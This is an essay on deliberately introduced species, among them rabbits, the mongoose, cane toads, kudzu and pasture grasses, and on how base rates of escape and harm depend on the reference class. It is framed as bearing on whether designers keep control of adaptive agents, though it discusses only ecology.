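# Deliberately introduced species as evidence on whether designers keep control of adaptive agents

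## What it means to lose control of an introduced species

A deliberate introduction is the intentional movement of a species outside its native range. Farming depends on this practice. Nine crops supply more than 70% of the world's food, and farmers grow all of them far beyond their natural ranges. That figure comes from *Deliberate Introductions of Species* (Ewel, O'Dowd and colleagues, 1999), written after a workshop in Hawaii for advocates and opponents of introductions. The paper adds that three genera of trees (eucalypts, pines and teak) make up 85% of industrial timber plantations, also largely outside their native ranges.

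Many introduced species stayed where people put them. Others spread, did unintended damage, or proved impossible to get rid of. How often does an organism that people chose and released for a purpose stay within the limits they expected? Biologists have used the record of introductions since 1983 as evidence in arguments about genetically engineered organisms, and writers on artificial intelligence have used it since 2022 in arguments about whether developers will keep control of the systems they build.

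Organisms are adaptive agents in the sense that they reproduce, disperse and evolve, none of which requires intelligence. Unlike a chemical spill, which thins out as it spreads, a breeding population can grow as it spreads. Its members also vary, and natural selection favours those that survive and breed best in the new place, whether or not they are the ones the introducers wanted. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, gives this local adaptation as one reason a species may stay scarce for decades before increasing rapidly.

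People who introduce species rarely design them. They choose an existing species, sometimes a particular subspecies or seed source, and decide where and in what numbers to introduce it. Australian researchers looking for insects to attack *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive wetland shrub, formally assessed at least 45 species, tested 32 of them in quarantine and released 14. They chose carefully, but the insects' traits had evolved elsewhere. Ewel and colleagues note that some traits that make an organism useful for pest control or soil improvement also make it a potentially dangerous invader. For example, a tree that grows fast on poor ground without tending is well suited to a plantation, and also to poor ground nearby.

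### From import to pest

Botanists used to describe invasions by the barriers a plant has to cross, while zoologists described them by the stages a population reaches. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two approaches into a scheme with four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread.

A species crosses the first barrier, geography, when people ship it to a new region. It may then face a second barrier, such as a cage or a quarantine laboratory. Biologists call it introduced once it is in the wild. Its individuals then have to survive and reproduce well enough, for long enough, that the population sustains itself. A population that breeds every year still dies out if its average growth rate over the years is negative. A species with a self-sustaining population is called established, or naturalised by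 botanists. Its descendants then have to disperse, and to survive and breed in places less and less like the one where they started. A species that does this at many sites is called invasive. Most species fail at one of these steps, and a rule of thumb called the tens rule is that about a tenth pass each one.

The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has reached several of these stages in different places. In Britain, escaped budgerigars do not live long. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying group bred between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida, the population grew and spread quite widely, then shrank again for unknown reasons. A stage therefore describes a population at a particular place and time, and a population can return to an earlier stage.

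"Pest" is different because it refers to harm. Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave harm out of their scheme. A species can do damage without ever establishing, as a single fox did on Garden Island in Western Australia, and it can also spread widely with no apparent damage, though they suspect that in most such cases the evidence of harm is merely missing. By contrast, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for the intergovernmental biodiversity platform IPBES, reserve "invasive" for established species with documented negative impacts. A percentage of "invasive" species is hard to interpret without knowing which definition its compilers used.

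### What the introducers intended

Many species arrive without anyone choosing to bring them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management* lists two routes that begin with a decision to bring in the species and several that do not. In "release in nature", people put the organism into the wild for some use there. In "escape from confinement", they import it for a farm, garden, zoo or aquarium, and it gets out. Accidental arrivals include weed seeds in grain shipments, animals in ships' ballast water, and species that pass through a new canal.

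An escape still begins with a deliberate introduction, because someone imported the organism on purpose, though without intending it to get out. In some groups, escapes outnumber releases. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* attributes 379 established fish species to escape from confinement, mainly from the aquarium trade and fish farming, and 107 to release in nature. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, deliberate routes matter most for plants and vertebrates, while most invertebrates, fungi and microbes are introduced by accident. A deliberate import can also carry other organisms accidentally. More than half of the apple and potato samples that American inspectors examined in quarantine between 1985 and 1994 carried disease organisms, mostly viruses.

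People who introduce a species on purpose have one of three intentions. They may want to keep it confined, like a fur animal in a cage or a fish in a tank; to grow it where they plant it, without a fence, like a timber tree or a garden shrub; or to have it spread by itself. The clearest example of the third is the biological control agent, a predator, parasite, herbivore or disease that people release to suppress a pest or weed. Blackburn and colleagues give the three situations separate codes, as captivity with explicit containment, cultivation with little or no containment, and direct release. The Convention on Biological Diversity puts forestry and farming under "escape from confinement" with zoos and fur farms, even though a mink has to get through a barrier to leave a fur farm and a pine seed can blow out of a plantation without meeting one.

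Whether spreading counts as failure depends on the intention. Pines are valuable plantation trees in South Africa, but they have also seeded themselves into water catchments and conservation areas. In the fynbos, the shrubland of the Cape, introduced pines and hakeas have cut the water yield of invaded catchments by 30–70%. For the foresters and their neighbours, that spread is a failure. In the Australian programme against the weed *Mimosa pigra*, by contrast, the moth *Carmenta mimosa* was meant to spread. It disperses slowly, so people carried it to new sites, and by 2004 it had almost reached the limits of the weed's distribution. Yet in the unified framework the moth has the same code, "fully invasive", as black wattle, an Australian tree that is among the worst invaders of South Africa.

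Cuthbert, Baso and colleagues, in *Parallel concepts and future opportunities across the biological control and invasion sciences*, treat biological control as a "planned invasion". The biology is the same, and in both cases a population is more likely to establish under high propagule pressure, meaning more individuals and more separate releases. Biological control workers usually know and set these numbers, while in other invasions they may be unknown. Because people intend some introduced species to spread, a count of those that spread can't measure loss of control until the cases are sorted by whether the spread was intended.

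### Four degrees of lost control

Loss of intended control comes in four degrees:

- the organism leaves confinement;
- it spreads past the area its introducers had in mind;
- it harms something they did not mean it to affect;
- they want it gone and cannot remove it.

These do not always follow one another. A budgerigar that flies out of a window in England and dies within weeks has escaped confinement but has not spread or done harm. The South African pines were never confined, but they spread beyond their plantations and then did harm. People release biological control agents deliberately and usually want them to spread widely, so much of the danger lies in harm to the wrong species, which specialists call a non-target effect. The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* helps to suppress introduced thistles on American rangeland, but it also reduces the reproduction of native thistles in national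 parks and nature reserves, and the number of insects that live on them. Its numbers on the native plants took about 20 years to build up.

Ewel and colleagues list small populations that people removed by acting at once, including rabbits in a Hawaiian national park and a fire ant in the Galápagos. Once a species has reproduced, dispersed and adapted, eradication quickly becomes less likely, and they judge it probably impossible to eradicate the starling from North America or the rabbit from Australia. But permanence is a loss of control only for people who want the species gone. The coconut palm has naturalised on tropical beaches almost everywhere, and people are generally happy with it. People can also disagree about the same plant. *Echium plantagineum* is called Salvation Jane in dry parts of South Australia, where livestock graze it in the dry season. In southern New South Wales, where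 farmers consider it poisonous to their animals, it is called Paterson's curse.

Losing control of a species is also different from the species failing at its purpose. Most species that people introduce for a particular job perform below expectation, and most never spread beyond the original site. The *Mimosa pigra* programme repeatedly released another insect, *Sibinia fastigiata*, in Australia, but it never established, so the introduction failed without any loss of control. The pines did their job and also escaped control. The fact that introductions usually disappoint therefore does not show that introducers usually lose control, nor does a species' success show that it was safe.

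Species that escape control differ in how much harm they do. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, define impact as any measurable change, whether negative, neutral or positive, and many species have impacts of more than one kind. Black locust holds soil and feeds bees but harms native biodiversity. European brown trout sustain major recreational fisheries in North America and New Zealand, and cause notable ecological damage in both. The golden apple snail cost the Philippines an estimated $28 million to $45 million in damaged rice in a single year. Roy and colleagues put the worldwide cost of biological invasions in 2019 above $423 billion, and find that invasive species contributed, alone or with other causes, to 60% of recorded extinctions. Those totals include accidental arrivals, so they don't measure the harm from deliberate introductions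 alone. They do show why a decision to introduce a species needs to account for the size of the possible harm as well as the rate of failure, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of an extinction may be worse than a one-in-two chance of a few stray garden plants.

### Rates and what to divide by

A base rate is the share of past cases of some kind in which an outcome occurred. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The past cases are the reference class, and the number of them is the denominator.

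In a hypothetical country, 200 releases, each of a different species, led to 60 established species, 12 of which did harm. The harmful share is 6% of releases (12/200) and 20% of established species (12/60). An official deciding whether to permit another release should start from 6%, because the new species may not establish. The 20% figure is the right starting point for a park ranger who has just found a self-sustaining population, but it would overstate the risk of a new release.

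Real records are less reliable than those in this example, and they can overstate or understate the rate of harm. Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, point out that the literature often treats failed introductions as anecdotes or ignores them. If 120 of the invented country's 140 failures had left no trace, the same 12 harmful species would make up 15% of the 80 known releases. Someone who counted only the famous disasters they remembered would get a rate close to 100%. Delays between introduction and invasion make the rate look too low. Around Brandenburg in Germany, where records of introductions go back 400 years, about half of 184 invasive woody species showed no sign of invading for more than 200 years after their introduction. If eight of the 48 harmless established species in the example became harmful over the next century, the rate per release would rise from 6%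 to 10%.

The success rate can also differ greatly depending on whether one counts species or releases. An introduction may succeed after earlier ones of the same species failed, as with starlings in New York. If a species fails nine times and then succeeds once, the success rate is 10% by release and 100% by species.

Choosing a reference class requires judgement. For a new insect introduced to eat a weed, the class could be all introduced species, all introduced insects, or only insects that passed tests of what they will eat. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so chance affects its rate more. The rate can differ considerably between classes. Roy and colleagues report documented harm for 6% of established alien plants and 22% of established alien invertebrates.

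Data on plants introduced to the Czech Republic show how much the choice of denominator alone can change a conclusion. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl, 2011) sorts 1,007 plant species that arrived after 1500 by how they arrived and what stage of invasion they had reached. It classes species as "invasive" based on their spread, whether or not they cause harm. The last two columns below divide the same number of invasive species by two different totals.

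| Route of arrival | Species recorded | Established (including invasive) | Invasive | Invasive, as share of recorded | Invasive, as share of established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released into the wild | 93 | 42 | 19 | 20% | 45% |
| Escaped from cultivation | 599 | 155 | 46 | 8% | 30% |
| Contaminant of goods | 443 | 76 | 23 | 5% | 30% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 50 | 13 | 5% | 26% |

Among all recorded species, plants that escaped from cultivation became invasive about one and a half times as often as those that arrived as contaminants. Among established species, the two groups became invasive about equally often. Cultivation therefore seems to have helped plants establish but to have made little difference afterwards. Plants that people sowed or planted directly in the wild became invasive most often on both measures, which Pyšek and colleagues attribute to people putting them in suitable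 places in large numbers. Some species arrived by more than one route, so they appear in more than one row.

The list also leaves out every plant that never escaped cultivation. Its 8% is a share of the species that did escape, so the share of all cultivated species that became invasive must be lower. How much lower depends on how many species Czech gardeners and farmers have grown since 1500. That number could be very large, judging by the more than 59,000 species and varieties offered in North American seed and nursery catalogues in the 1990s.

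## Animals released without testing, 1850 to the 1970s

People who released birds in the nineteenth century often recorded the species, the place, and sometimes the number released. Most of the releases failed, and the records include many of these failures, so birds are among the few groups for which attempts as well as successes can be counted. By contrast, nobody counted all the plants that Czech gardeners grew.

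### The acclimatisation societies

Acclimatisation societies, which set out to establish foreign species, became active in New Zealand and Australia around 1860. Similar bodies released birds in New York, Cincinnati and Portland, Oregon. Their members wanted game to hunt and ornamental birds. Settlers also wanted food and, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, an Australian guide to pest animals, a new country that felt more like England. Some introducers hoped that birds would eat insect pests. People may have brought the house sparrow to New York in the early 1850s for that reason or out of nostalgia, according to Holmes's *A plague of weasels and ticks*, a history of animal introductions in Jamaica.

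People at the time regarded the societies as scientific bodies, but scientists sometimes disapproved of what they did. When enthusiasts in New Zealand wanted to introduce weasels and ferrets to kill rabbits, the Cambridge zoologist Alfred Newton advised against it. They went ahead in 1884. The rabbits survived, and the new predators, especially stoats, helped drive several native birds into decline or extinction (Clout and Russell, *Predators*).

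Many birds died at sea before they could be released. The ship *Matoaka* left England for New Zealand with 444 birds and arrived 94 days later with 166. Of 150 larks that sailed for Australia in July 1860, seven survived. Moulton and Cropper (2014) describe these voyages in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, which studies what happened to the songbirds that reached land. Between 1850 and 1900, people released 50 songbird species at nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Seventeen species established populations at one or more sites, and the other 33 failed everywhere they were released.

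John Long's 1981 catalogue, *Introduced Birds of the World*, lists 426 introduced species, of which just over 200 had definitely or probably established. The Global Avian Invasions Atlas had raised the totals to 973 introduced and 420 established by 2014. In both, a little under half of the species established. In a dataset that counts separate introductions instead of species, 311 of 832 (37%) succeeded. In New Zealand the figure was 93 of 231 (40%).

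The societies wanted their birds to breed and spread, so these percentages show how often introducers got the population they wanted. They don't measure how often people later regretted the introductions.

### Numbers released and the Allee effect

Ecologists have used these records mainly to study why some introductions succeed. Their most common explanation is propagule pressure, which means the number of individuals released and the number of separate releases. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (Moulton and Cropper, 2019) lists counts that can be used to group the 832 introductions by the number of birds released.

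| Birds released | Introductions | Established | Share established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

Larger releases should do better for two reasons. One is that fifty birds would probably survive bad luck, such as a storm or a run of male chicks, that can wipe out five. If each bird has a small independent chance *p* of founding a lasting line of descendants, the chance that at least one of *N* birds does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 2%, this is about 10% for five birds and 64% for fifty.

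The other reason is the Allee effect, in which individuals do worse because there are few of them. Five birds scattered over a forest may never find mates, and those that do may have to breed with relatives. In the formula, *p* falls as *N* falls. If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold below which deaths outnumber births on average. If that threshold is 20 birds, a release of 15 will usually dwindle even in good habitat, while a release of 40 will usually grow. Someone with 60 birds could release them all together to get past the threshold, or in six groups of ten to improve the odds that at least one group lands somewhere suitable. The bird records can't be used to separate the Allee effect from bad luck, since both would make small releases fail more often.

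Moulton and Cropper doubt that the number of birds released matters as much as most ecologists believe. They found no trend among releases of two to ten birds, and none when they sorted all 832 introductions into 38 size classes. They also point out that the historical totals can mislead, because managers often added game birds to already established populations. A large total may therefore be a result of success rather than its cause. A species could also fail in one country and establish in another. In their earlier study, the skylark established at all six sites in Australia and New Zealand but failed at all three in the United States. Of 17 game bird species released in the continental United States, 13 always failed there, but ten of those 13 established elsewhere.

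Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same 832 introductions and found a clear effect of numbers. Their main objection was that the earlier analysis had not properly handled the differences in size among the 38 classes, which ranged from four introductions to 227. They attribute the fall in the success rate among the largest releases to game birds, which people released in huge numbers (the data include a total of more than four million common pheasants) and which establish less often than other birds released in equal numbers. Once the analysis allowed for the type of bird and the place, a release ten times larger had about 2.6 times the odds of establishment. To address the possibility that success encouraged further releases, they cite earlier work in which numbers still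 predicted the outcome among birds released all at once.

Experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the numbers in advance. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (2018), Cassey, Delean and colleagues combined 11 experimental studies on various animals and found that a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. Most of the difference came between 10 and 100 founders.

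The number of birds released matters, but Moulton and Cropper are right that it leaves much unexplained. In the reanalysis, it accounted for about an eighth of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the place raised the share explained to nearly half. A large release can't make up for an unsuitable climate. Small releases sometimes succeeded, since 18 of the 67 introductions recorded as two birds established, though some of these may have included birds that nobody recorded.

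### Rabbits in Australia

Thomas Austin, an English settler in Victoria, wanted to hunt rabbits on his estate, Barwon Park. His family in Somerset sent him domestic rabbits and wild ones caught near their home, and 24 arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. There is no sign that he checked anything first, and earlier introductions would have reassured him. The first British fleet had brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788. By 1859 people had imported rabbits into mainland Australia more than 90 times, and had released them into the wild at least 30% of those times. Some releases had produced local colonies, but none had overrun the country.

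The figures in this paragraph come from *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022). Within three years, Austin's rabbits numbered in the thousands. In 1865 he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate, citing this as proof of how well English rabbits bred. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year and reached the west coast by 1906. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal. Farmers abandoned properties because of them. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, even after the government released viruses to kill them.

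Historians had long blamed Austin for the invasion, but an earlier genetic study had concluded that the invasive rabbits came from several introductions. Alves and colleagues compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia and the rest from Tasmania, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. Fifty-seven of the 62 belonged to a single group that stretched across the continent. Genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if a few rabbits had founded each new population in turn. The group's closest British relatives lived in the south-west, near the Austin family's village. The other five mainland rabbits, from Sydney and a nearby national park, came from separate introductions that had stayed local.

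The reason this release succeeded where so many had failed is less certain. Alves and colleagues credit the rabbits' wild ancestry. Most earlier imports were domestic animals, and observers described tame rabbits with fancy coats and floppy ears, traits poorly suited to the bush. The rival explanation is that sheep farmers had changed the land by spreading pasture and killing predators. Alves and colleagues answer that if pasture were the whole explanation, many local colonies would have expanded at about the same time, but they found genetic evidence of only one expansion.

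That is a good argument against land use as the sole cause, but it doesn't prove that wild genes were the trigger. The rabbit from the national park had more wild British ancestry than any of the others, yet its population never spread, possibly because Austin's rabbits already occupied the surrounding country. New Zealand's history is similarly ambiguous. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* describes domestic rabbits that did not spread far after the 1820s and wild ones that spread very fast after the late 1850s, but it also notes that the wild rabbits followed the advance of sheep grazing.

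Whichever explanation is right, the earlier introductions were a poor guide to the one in 1859. Someone estimating the risk from the previous 90 importations would have put it close to zero. Those importations involved the same species, but mostly a different kind of rabbit, and some took place before there was much pasture for rabbits to eat.

### The mongoose in Jamaica

By one estimate from the 1870s, a large sugar estate in Jamaica lost about a fifth of its produce to rats. William Bancroft Espeut, a planter, later described his remedy, the Indian mongoose, to the Zoological Society of London in *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica*. By his account, other people had already tried three animals. Burrowing fleas killed the ferrets. Toads brought from Barbados in 1844 were useless against the rats, made a disagreeable noise and ate chickens and eggs. An ant from Cuba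 killed young rats in a few districts, but also puppies and even calves.

Espeut's wife had kept a pet mongoose in Ceylon and had often seen it kill rats. When he made inquiries, friends who had lived in India praised the animal, and a ship's captain assured him that one mongoose had cleared the ship of rats in a few weeks. Espeut found "nothing against the proposal, and very much in favour of it". He had asked his informants about rats, and none of them had any reason to know how mongooses would affect Jamaican birds and reptiles.

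Nine mongooses landed in February 1872, four males and five females, one of them pregnant. Espeut released them on his estate in four groups. By his account the rats were doing much less damage within six months, and within two years he had almost stopped spending money on killing them. Neighbours who had laughed at him bought mongooses from people who trapped them on his land. Espeut put the benefit to the island at more than £150,000 a year, and the government botanist thought £100,000 a safe estimate. Cocoa exports rose more than tenfold between 1875 and 1880, which Espeut also credited to the mongoose.

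He had an obvious interest in the result, and cocoa exports can rise for other reasons. Still, a planter knows what he spends on rat-catchers, so the early relief on his own estate was probably real. But Clout and Russell report that mongooses generally failed to control rats on the islands where people released them.

The harm was visible within ten years. Espeut himself wrote in 1882 that quail and other ground-nesting birds had become scarcer, though he thought the benefits far greater. Small farmers had noticed sooner, because the mongooses took their poultry. According to *Rats and the mongoose in Jamaica*, scientists had also seen a rapid decline by 1882 in waterfowl, ground lizards and the yellow snake, which was a good rat-catcher. By then mongooses lived in every part of the island. In 1890 the governor appointed a commission to consider what to do about them.

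Ticks also multiplied, and colonists blamed the loss of the birds and reptiles that had eaten them. A British official who arrived in 1896 found a bowl of oil and a feather in his bedroom for removing ticks. Holmes describes how colonial administrators and naturalists then argued that the balance of nature was restoring itself, because mongooses and ticks both seemed to be declining. In Holmes's view, this argument let them overlook the lasting damage and keep supporting introductions.

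Praise for the mongoose had spread faster than complaints about it. By 1882 Espeut and others had sent mongooses to Cuba, Puerto Rico, Grenada and Barbados, and Espeut wondered why Australia and New Zealand did not use them against rabbits. The following year a sugar planter brought seven to Hawaii. He had watched mongooses abroad and said that they would not touch poultry, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Nupepa's *Mongoose, where it all began, 1883*. Hays and Conant, in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species*, count at least 45 islands and one mainland where people introduced the species between 1872 and 1979.

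Biologists blame the mongoose for the extinction of the barred-wing rail in Fiji, and the Global Invasive Species Database's *Herpestes javanicus* links it to the possible loss of the Jamaica petrel. It also contributed to the collapse of the Jamaican iguana, which naturalists believed extinct for much of the twentieth century until its rediscovery in 1990. Researchers pieced together most of this evidence long after the events. Lewis et al. (2011) consider the Japanese island of Amami a stronger case, because people introduced mongooses there as late as 1979 and biologists could study the damage as it happened.

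### The cane toad in Queensland

More than fifty years after Espeut's paper, Queensland imported the same toad that he had dismissed as a nuisance. This time it was meant to control the greyback and other native beetles, whose grubs eat the roots of sugar cane. In 1932 the researcher Raquel Dexter told a congress of sugar scientists in Puerto Rico that the toad controlled beetles there. Delegates came from Hawaii, which imported toads that year, and from Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations. The bureau's entomologist Reginald Mungomery collected 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935. All but one survived the journey, and on 19 August he released 2,400 of their young around Gordonvale.

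The bureau's entomologists had studied cane beetles for about 25 years and had tested insecticides, fungi and native insects against them. According to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, Australia's national science council, the Queensland government and the sugar industry all supported introducing the toad. An Argentinian moth had just destroyed vast stands of prickly pear, an introduced cactus, and this success made biological control look very promising. Officials said they had inquired carefully in the places where the toad already lived and had found no objection to it.

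Nobody tested whether the toads would eat Queensland's beetles, or what they would do to Queensland's wildlife. The lack of evidence about the beetles was apparent at the time. *Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012), a history drawn from newspapers, reprints a Rockhampton newspaper article explaining that Puerto Rican beetles return to the soil every morning, where a toad can catch them. Queensland's greyback beetles spend about two weeks in the trees. The article also addressed whether the toad might become a pest, and reported no reason to think so.

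Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, publicly disagreed and warned that the toad, which had no enemies, ate anything and bred all year, might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the cactus. Fellow scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of incurable bias. But the federal health authorities listened, and by late November 1935 they had banned further releases. Cane growers protested, and Queensland's premier and agriculture minister pressed the prime minister, who lifted the ban in September 1936. Even a permanent ban would probably have come too late, because thousands of young toads were already loose in two districts.

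The damage took far longer to notice than it had in Jamaica. In 1938 the agriculture minister ridiculed a report that a toad had poisoned a greyhound. In 1947 graziers complained that toads were fouling water for their livestock 40 miles from the nearest cane, and the agriculture department replied that inquiries before the import had shown no such danger. That year the head of the sugar bureau conceded that the toads had not been much use against cane beetles, though he praised them for killing large numbers of snakes, usually dying themselves in the process. Biologists now regard the poisoning of native predators that eat the toads as the main harm. In 1975, 40 years after the release, researchers from the Queensland Museum published the first survey of the toads' effect on native animals.

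Cane toads, which have evolved to travel faster as they spread, now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. The damage they do varies widely between species. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards found in northern Australia, declined by more than 90% when the toads arrived and remain rare. Lace monitors on the east coast also suffer at first, but are still common in many places that toads colonised long ago.

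The sugar industry seems to have gained nothing from the toads. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the toads' release. They suggest that the toads killed the beetles' predators, eating ants and poisoning lizards, and that crop-eating rodents became more common. These effects may have outweighed the benefit of any beetles the toads ate.

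### The rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands

People introduced the giant African snail to many tropical islands, where it became a pest. From the 1950s, officials released predatory snails to control it. The best known was the rosy wolfsnail, from the south-eastern United States. Clout and Russell call this one of the most notoriously disastrous attempts at biological control. The giant snails persisted, and the predators wiped out several native snail species on Tahiti, Hawaii and other islands.

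Even eradicating the wolfsnail would not reverse the harm, because a snail species that lives on only one island has no outside population from which to replace it. Rabbits can also cause enormous losses, but they can still leave something to restore.

### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

All four animals had broad diets. A mongoose that runs short of rats can live on lizards and eggs, so mongoose numbers need not fall when rat numbers do, and mongooses can keep hunting a rare species until none are left. A predator that depended on the pest would decline along with it.

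The people who introduced the mongoose and the toad looked for evidence that the animals killed the target pests, but no one ran a trial on native wildlife. They asked people in India, Puerto Rico and Hawaii, who could not have known about species that lived only in Jamaica or Queensland. Early reports of success had the same bias, since planters kept track of rats and had little reason to count lizards. Those reports encouraged more releases, and the ones from Jamaica encouraged releases on dozens of other islands. None of the introducers could recall the animals. They could only stop releasing more, as the federal health authorities briefly did in 1935.

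These four cases can't show that releasing an untested generalist usually ends in disaster, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Many releases with the same features had little effect. The ferrets released in Jamaica had a broad diet and no trial, and they died out. The Spinoff's *NZ's close shave with the mongoose* reports that New Zealand farmers imported 15 mongooses in one shipment and nine or ten in another. The country still has no mongooses, even though Espeut had started with just nine. Several later shipments to Jamaica also perished, including some mongooses that planters had bought in a London market.

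The bird catalogues come closest to a full list of releases, but they record whether a species became established, not what it did afterwards. The four cases show how large the harm can be, and that a few years to four decades can pass before anyone measures it.

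## Plants introduced by governments and nurseries, 1900 to today

Governments in the twentieth century imported thousands of plants, often to find out which would be useful, and some kept registers. Researchers can use these registers to calculate how often the imports caused trouble. They can't do that from the famous animal cases, such as those of Espeut and Mungomery, who each imported one kind of animal to deal with one kind of pest.

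### Import offices, soil programmes and nurseries

Australia, New Zealand and the United States set up government departments to introduce useful plants. *It was no accident* (Cook and Dias, 2006) counts 145,000 official accessions (batches of seed or other plant material) in Australia over more than 70 years, from more than 8,200 species. More than 2,200 of these species were grasses, about twice the number native to Australia and over a fifth of the world's grass species. A similar number were legumes, the family that includes clover and beans.

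The Australian government wanted the continent to support as many people as possible, and for most of the twentieth century plant researchers worked on transforming its landscapes to feed far more livestock. A northern cattle station can cover thousands of square kilometres, which is too much land to weed, water or resow. A good pasture plant therefore had to survive drought and grazing, seed itself, and compete with the plants already growing there. *Responsible use of exotic tropical pasture cultivars* (McIvor and McIntyre, 1997) lists colonising ability and the capacity to dominate vegetation, which are also typical traits of weeds, among the important characteristics of pasture varieties.

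Soil conservation officers wanted a plant that would quickly cover bare, worn-out ground without further attention. Nurseries needed flowers and foliage that gardeners would buy, but shrubs that were easy to propagate and hard to kill were also cheaper to produce and easier to sell.

A pasture that reseeds itself saves the grazier money, so many of these introducers wanted their plants to reproduce, but mostly on the land where they had planted them.

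### Kudzu in the American South

Kudzu is an Asian climbing vine. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, Americans first planted it as a home ornamental, then as livestock fodder, and finally to control soil erosion. In the 1930s and 1940s, the federal Soil Erosion Service and its successor, the Soil Conservation Service, promoted this last use to southern landowners. They gave away about 85 million plants, according to the Alabama Cooperative Extension System (2018). The government also paid farmers up to $8 an acre to plant kudzu, and the Civilian Conservation Corps, a public work programme, planted more.

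Railway and highway builders used kudzu to cover the bare slopes they had cut. Channing Cope, a journalist and radio host in Georgia, founded the Kudzu Club of America. The club had about 20,000 members and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, aimed to plant eight million acres. Towns held kudzu festivals and crowned kudzu queens.

Estimates of how much kudzu people planted differ by a factor of six. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Kudzu* gives 500,000 acres after a decade of planting, Smithsonian Magazine gives a little more than a million by 1945, and the Alabama extension service gives about three million by 1946. Many of the early plantings died. Farmers could not make money from the vine, and once the payments stopped they ploughed much of it under or let livestock graze it away. By 1952 the Soil Conservation Service no longer recommended kudzu.

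By then kudzu was growing where people didn't want it, and it damages or kills other plants by smothering them under layers of leaves. A 1993 congressional study estimated that it cost about $50 million a year in lost farm and timber production. Kudzu may also have failed to stop the erosion it was planted to control. Mark Weaver, a plant pathologist at the Agricultural Research Service, says that gullies still form underneath it, where people can't see them.

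Removing an established patch typically takes about ten years of repeated herbicide treatment. According to Mississippi State University, government programmes have paid landowners up to $87 an acre for this work. Adjusted for inflation, that is probably no more than the $8 an acre that earlier landowners received for planting it.

In 2010, the US Forest Service found kudzu on about 227,000 acres of southern forest, or roughly 0.1% of the total. The same report found Asian privet, a shrub that is less well known, on 3.2 million acres. The kudzu figure excludes towns, where experts estimate it covers another 500,000 acres, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. The two figures total about 730,000 acres, around a tenth of the seven to nine million that kudzu is reputed to cover, though they exclude kudzu on farmland and rural roadsides.

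Smithsonian Magazine treats the larger figure as a myth that grew from the roadside plantings, which travellers saw and livestock could not reach. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia, kudzu did once cover millions of acres, and landowners have since pushed it back with goats, herbicides and some help from an Asian insect that eats it. Both accounts may be partly right, and only an earlier survey using the same methods could settle the question. But kudzu may well cover less land today than people planted with it. It did escape control and cause real harm, but a reader who knew it only by reputation would overestimate its extent about tenfold.

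### The northern Australian pasture count

The ecologist Mark Lonsdale came much closer to a complete record of a deliberate programme. In *Inviting Trouble* (1994), he followed 463 grass and legume species that were new pasture candidates in northern Australia between 1947 and 1985. He classed a species as useful if it was later recommended for pastures and as a weed if it was later listed as one, so a species could be both.

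| | Listed as a weed | Not listed as a weed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Not useful | 43 | 399 | 442 |
| Total | 60 | 403 | 463 |

About 5% of the species proved useful and 13% became weeds. Only four, fewer than one in a hundred, were useful without also being weeds. Most, 86%, were neither. Lonsdale started from the imports rather than from the plants that later became noticeable, so the percentages include the species that failed. In 1947, 13% would have been a reasonable estimate of the chance that another imported pasture species would end up on a weed list.

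A place on a weed list doesn't necessarily mean that a plant does serious harm. *Are High-Impact Species Predictable?* (van Klinken, Panetta and Coutts, 2013) found that 93.5% of the 155 tropical and subtropical grasses established in Australia had been called weeds by someone. The study checked each grass for specific evidence of serious harm. To count as an environmental problem, a grass had to dominate vegetation in a nature reserve after spreading there naturally, without heavy disturbance by people. To count as a farming problem, it had to force farmers into targeted control work or a significant change of practice.

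Twenty-one grasses met these criteria: 13 for harm to the environment, seven for harm to grazing and five for harm to crops, with four counted in two categories. An earlier study had listed 64 major weeds. People had imported at least 1,000 tropical and subtropical grass species, so about 2% became seriously harmful by this stricter test. The rate for deliberate imports is slightly lower, because five of the seven grazing weeds arrived as seed contaminants. The recount covers more of Australia and a longer period than Lonsdale's but excludes legumes, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, much of the 13% could be species that merely grow wild.

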